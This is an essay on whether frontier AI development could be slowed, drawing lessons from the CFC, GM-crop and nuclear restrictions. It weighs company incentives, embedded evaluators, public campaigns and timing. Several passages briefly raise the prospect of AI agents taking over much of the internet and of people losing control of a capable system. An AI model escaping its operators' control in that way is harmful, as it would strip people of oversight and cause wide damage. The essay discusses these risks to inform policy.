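The small number of leading producers should make a limit easier to agree on. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantial sellers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. But many more developers release open-weight models, and the best of these are close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on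 tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

If only the leaders stopped, they would lose their lead in less than a year. The followers might slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' products. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over Chinese ones.

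Military rivalry makes AI look more like nuclear weapons than like CFCs. In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei prefers to compare an AI agreement to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements he thinks possible with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then tests before release, then a speed limit on models that build better models. The missile comparison is weakest for the speed limit, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

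To address this problem, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work at each developer with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would follow. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and computers could learn more than anyone could from satellite images. But this only works at companies that let evaluators in, and no Chinese developer has offered to.

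AI experts agree more than experts did in the GM case, though on a modest demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the industry should go more slowly but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected even a slowdown, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). By 1988, when chemists could measure the damage from CFCs, they agreed more firmly than AI experts do now.

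A limit on training new models would let the billion people who use AI keep the models they already have, so they are a smaller obstacle to such a limit than they seem. They would lose later benefits, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Voters seldom miss a product that nobody has made yet, but patients waiting for a cure might, and companies that had planned to sell it would.

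### What would put an AI developer in DuPont's position

DuPont came to support a binding limit when its CFC business was doing poorly and it expected American rules anyway. A treaty would also restrain its foreign rivals, and a ban would create a market for its expensive substitutes. A leading AI developer also has reason to expect rules and to want them to bind its competitors, but its business is growing and it has no substitute to sell.

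AI companies face a real threat of regulation. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, by Parekh's count. By September, members of Congress were calling for action before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

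Whether a limit would raise a developer's profits depends on which developers it binds. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on each new model, releases one every four months, and earns $2 billion a month while its newest model is better than any free model. Free models catch up with each release after four months, and that release then earns nothing. In a year the company takes in $24 billion, spends $18 billion on three models, and keeps $6 billion.

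Now suppose a treaty makes every developer in the world go half as fast. The company releases a model every eight months, and free models take eight months to catch up. It still takes in $24 billion a year but spends only $9 billion on training, so its profit rises to $15 billion. If the limit applies only to the leading American companies, free models still catch up in four months, and for the next four months the company has nothing better to sell than what is free. It takes in $12 billion, spends $9 billion and keeps $3 billion, half of what it made with no limit.

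Real customers would not all leave as soon as a free model caught up, and they might pay less for models that improved more slowly. Still, the example shows how one company could sincerely want a worldwide limit while opposing a national one. DuPont was in much the same position after the American aerosol ban.

The ozone treaty's threat of a trade ban helped persuade other countries to join. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over advanced chips, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Chips are easier to stop at a border than finished models, which people can copy over the internet.

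Frontier AI differs most clearly from the DuPont case in the substitute. DuPont's was a different chemical from a new factory, whereas a safer AI model is largely the same product, made more slowly and with more testing. A law could create something like DuPont's market if it allowed banks, hospitals and government offices to buy only models that independent evaluators had approved. A developer that passed easily could then charge more, and small rivals would struggle to pay for the tests. That would give the leading developers a reason to defend the law for years, but it would also be close to what Sacks warned about.

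In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) distrusts the companies' motives for another reason. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits the company in the lead. DuPont's motives were also mixed, and the treaty it supported still worked, so self-interest alone is a poor reason to reject a company's proposal, though it is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

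AI companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products could look like a cartel under competition law. DuPont did not have this difficulty, because governments negotiated the limits on CFCs. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would need government support, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

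So far the companies have given up little. On 30 November Anthropic promised not to use any new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) adds that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

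The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the offered speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). DuPont also began with a modest offer, but by the time it went further, a treaty was in place to turn its new position into a rule.

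### Whether campaigners still lack allies

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, who estimated the effects of past protests, also drew lessons for AI from the GM case. He argued that small protests can work, since no huge crowd marched against GM crops in the late 1990s. He thought a trigger event need not be a disaster, because neither mad cow disease nor Dolly the sheep had shown any harm from GM food. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody in power clearly supported a pause.

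AI has since had its trigger events. The Hugging Face breach changed the debate within weeks. The company heads' appeals in September also followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of a threat to humanity.

Campaigners also now have allies in Congress and at AI companies. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, called for an agreement with China on inspections and basic safety standards.

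Some politicians now support a pause, but Harrison's judgement still holds if it means that a pause lacks allies who can bring it about. Unlike a GM crop in Europe, a training run needs no official permission that allies could block, so Sanders and Casar have to pass a law. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could still veto their bill. In September the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach", though it sued in November to freeze new models.

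Harrison himself doubted that campaigners could repeat the supermarket victories, because AI is spread across thousands of products and many people use it for free. A boycott would also have little effect on investors who are counting on future profits.

### Railways or CFCs

One of Harrison's critics replied that AI resembles railways more than CFCs, because none of the technologies Harrison discussed promised such large profits or looked so important to national competitiveness. Governments kept building railways, though they eventually made them safer with better brakes and signals. On this view, politicians will treat AI as they treated CFCs only if scientists clearly agree that it could cause a catastrophe, and campaigners should direct politicians to those scientists.

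The same critic feared that politicians who only want to calm the public would adopt the wrong rules. The local bans on data centres give him some support, since they hardly target dangerous training. But the railway comparison is weaker than it seems, because railways were never at risk of escaping their operators' control and their builders did not ask governments to slow them down. Public opposition has also defeated some expensive technologies, such as German reactors.

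### Insiders and outsiders

The fullest case against a popular AI safety movement is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. Leicht argues that movements hold on to simple demands while the right policy keeps changing. For example, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an unworkable rule. He also expects people worried about jobs, the environment or big business to take over such a movement, because their causes are easier to explain. And he fears that opponents would blame serious researchers for every foolish protest.

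Leicht credited public opinion with the 99–1 Senate vote that saved state AI laws in 2025. He thought it swayed senators because the anger looked spontaneous, and that they could have dismissed it if donors had organised it. He recommended narrow groups with real constituencies, such as the youth organisation Encode, which campaigns against sexual images of children.

His prediction about takeover has largely come true, though not quite as he imagined. The biggest movement connected with AI is about electricity bills, but local residents built it themselves rather than taking it over from safety campaigners. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* draws the opposite lesson from such concerns. It argues that correcting people's mistakes about data centres sounds like contempt, and that worries about a tiny elite's wealth and power lead to many of the same policies as worries about safety.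 The second claim may be true of oversight laws, but it is less true of zoning bans.

Defenders of mobilisation answer that insiders' victories don't last. Transformer cites as examples Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked, and the EU's AI Act, parts of which governments have delayed. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US thinks safety researchers trust certain companies too much and compares this to trusting Exxon on climate change. Companies can also point to their safety staff while building stronger models as fast as before.

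Events in Washington that September gave them a strong example. The company heads had called for binding rules, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that some also asked the United Nations for controls. Within three weeks, on 29 September, they signed a set of voluntary standards with Trump instead, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The insiders did get something, since the accord encouraged embedded evaluators.

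Both sides fear polarisation. De Simone wants support from both parties because he watched climate change become a partisan cause in the United States. But confrontation does not always cause that damage. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed almost everyone, yet researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with drawing attention to home insulation, attention that moderate groups then turned into policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates in this way if the public can tell them apart, but he doubts the public could do so when the same donors may fund both.

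The past cases support a division of labour between public pressure and expert initiative more than they support relying on either alone. The lawyers who sued over CFCs and the chemists who advised governments did not need to belong to one movement or agree on tactics. Their work was complementary because a court deadline forced officials to decide, and the chemists had a workable rule to offer. There is now plenty of public anger about AI, and there are several draft rules, but little forces officials in Washington to make a decision.

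### What each view predicts

If experts and officials usually bring restrictions about, the next binding rules should closely resemble the specialists' proposals, with evaluators inside companies and a waiting period before a model improves its successor. The rules should also follow new technical findings more closely than elections. This view would be doubtful if most leading researchers agreed on a specific limit and the United States had still adopted nothing like it two years later, or if Congress passed a strict law that most of those researchers had opposed.

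If the public-pressure view is right, binding limits will come after politicians lose seats over AI, and will come first where voters have organised. The Congress elected in November 2026 is a fair test, since anger over data centres helped some of its members win. If voters stay angry but Congress passes no restrictions on AI development before the 2028 election, the view looks weak. A strict federal law passed while voters cared mostly about other things would also count against it.

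If the cost view is right, governments will ban technologies they have little use for, such as models that help amateurs make biological weapons, and will accept delays too short to change who is ahead. The record to late 2026 fits this well. OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's six-week delay and the government's twenty-day delay were all shorter than the four months by which closed models lead open ones. A verified agreement under which the United States gave up part of its lead would be strong evidence against the cost view, as would a company keeping a profitable model off the market for half a year while a rival sold a similar one.

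We would learn little from a binding law passed just after a disaster, because all three views could explain it. Records of what officials feared before they voted would be more useful, as they were in the nuclear freeze case.

### Whether restraint has to come before the first serious accident

Several past restrictions came before anyone was hurt. Biologists paused recombinant DNA work over a potential hazard, European governments stopped approving GM crops though no one had been injured, and nobody has yet made mirror bacteria. Most of these limits required little sacrifice at the time. Sweden's decision to give up the bomb is the most encouraging exception, because the country's commander-in-chief had wanted the weapon. The test ban, the ozone treaty and Germany's final decision on nuclear power, however, all followed a visible shock.

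Waiting for a shock before restricting a technology is safer when the damage builds slowly. Governments signed the ozone treaty 28 months after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and the atmosphere could still recover. The test ban came more than nine years after the Bravo explosion. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is roughly right, a second serious accident may happen before a legislature can pass a law in response to the first. And if people lost control of a much more capable system, they might be unable to pass a law afterwards.

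Restraint can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since his company spent the next three years building stronger models. But a six-month pause then would still have left open what to do with the time.

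Germany's earlier phase-out law and Europe's permit system for GM crops let governments act quickly once opinion turned. Governments can prepare for AI in the same way, by training inspectors and giving officials the power in advance to stop a dangerous training run. This preparation won't help with an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, because officials can't recall the copies.
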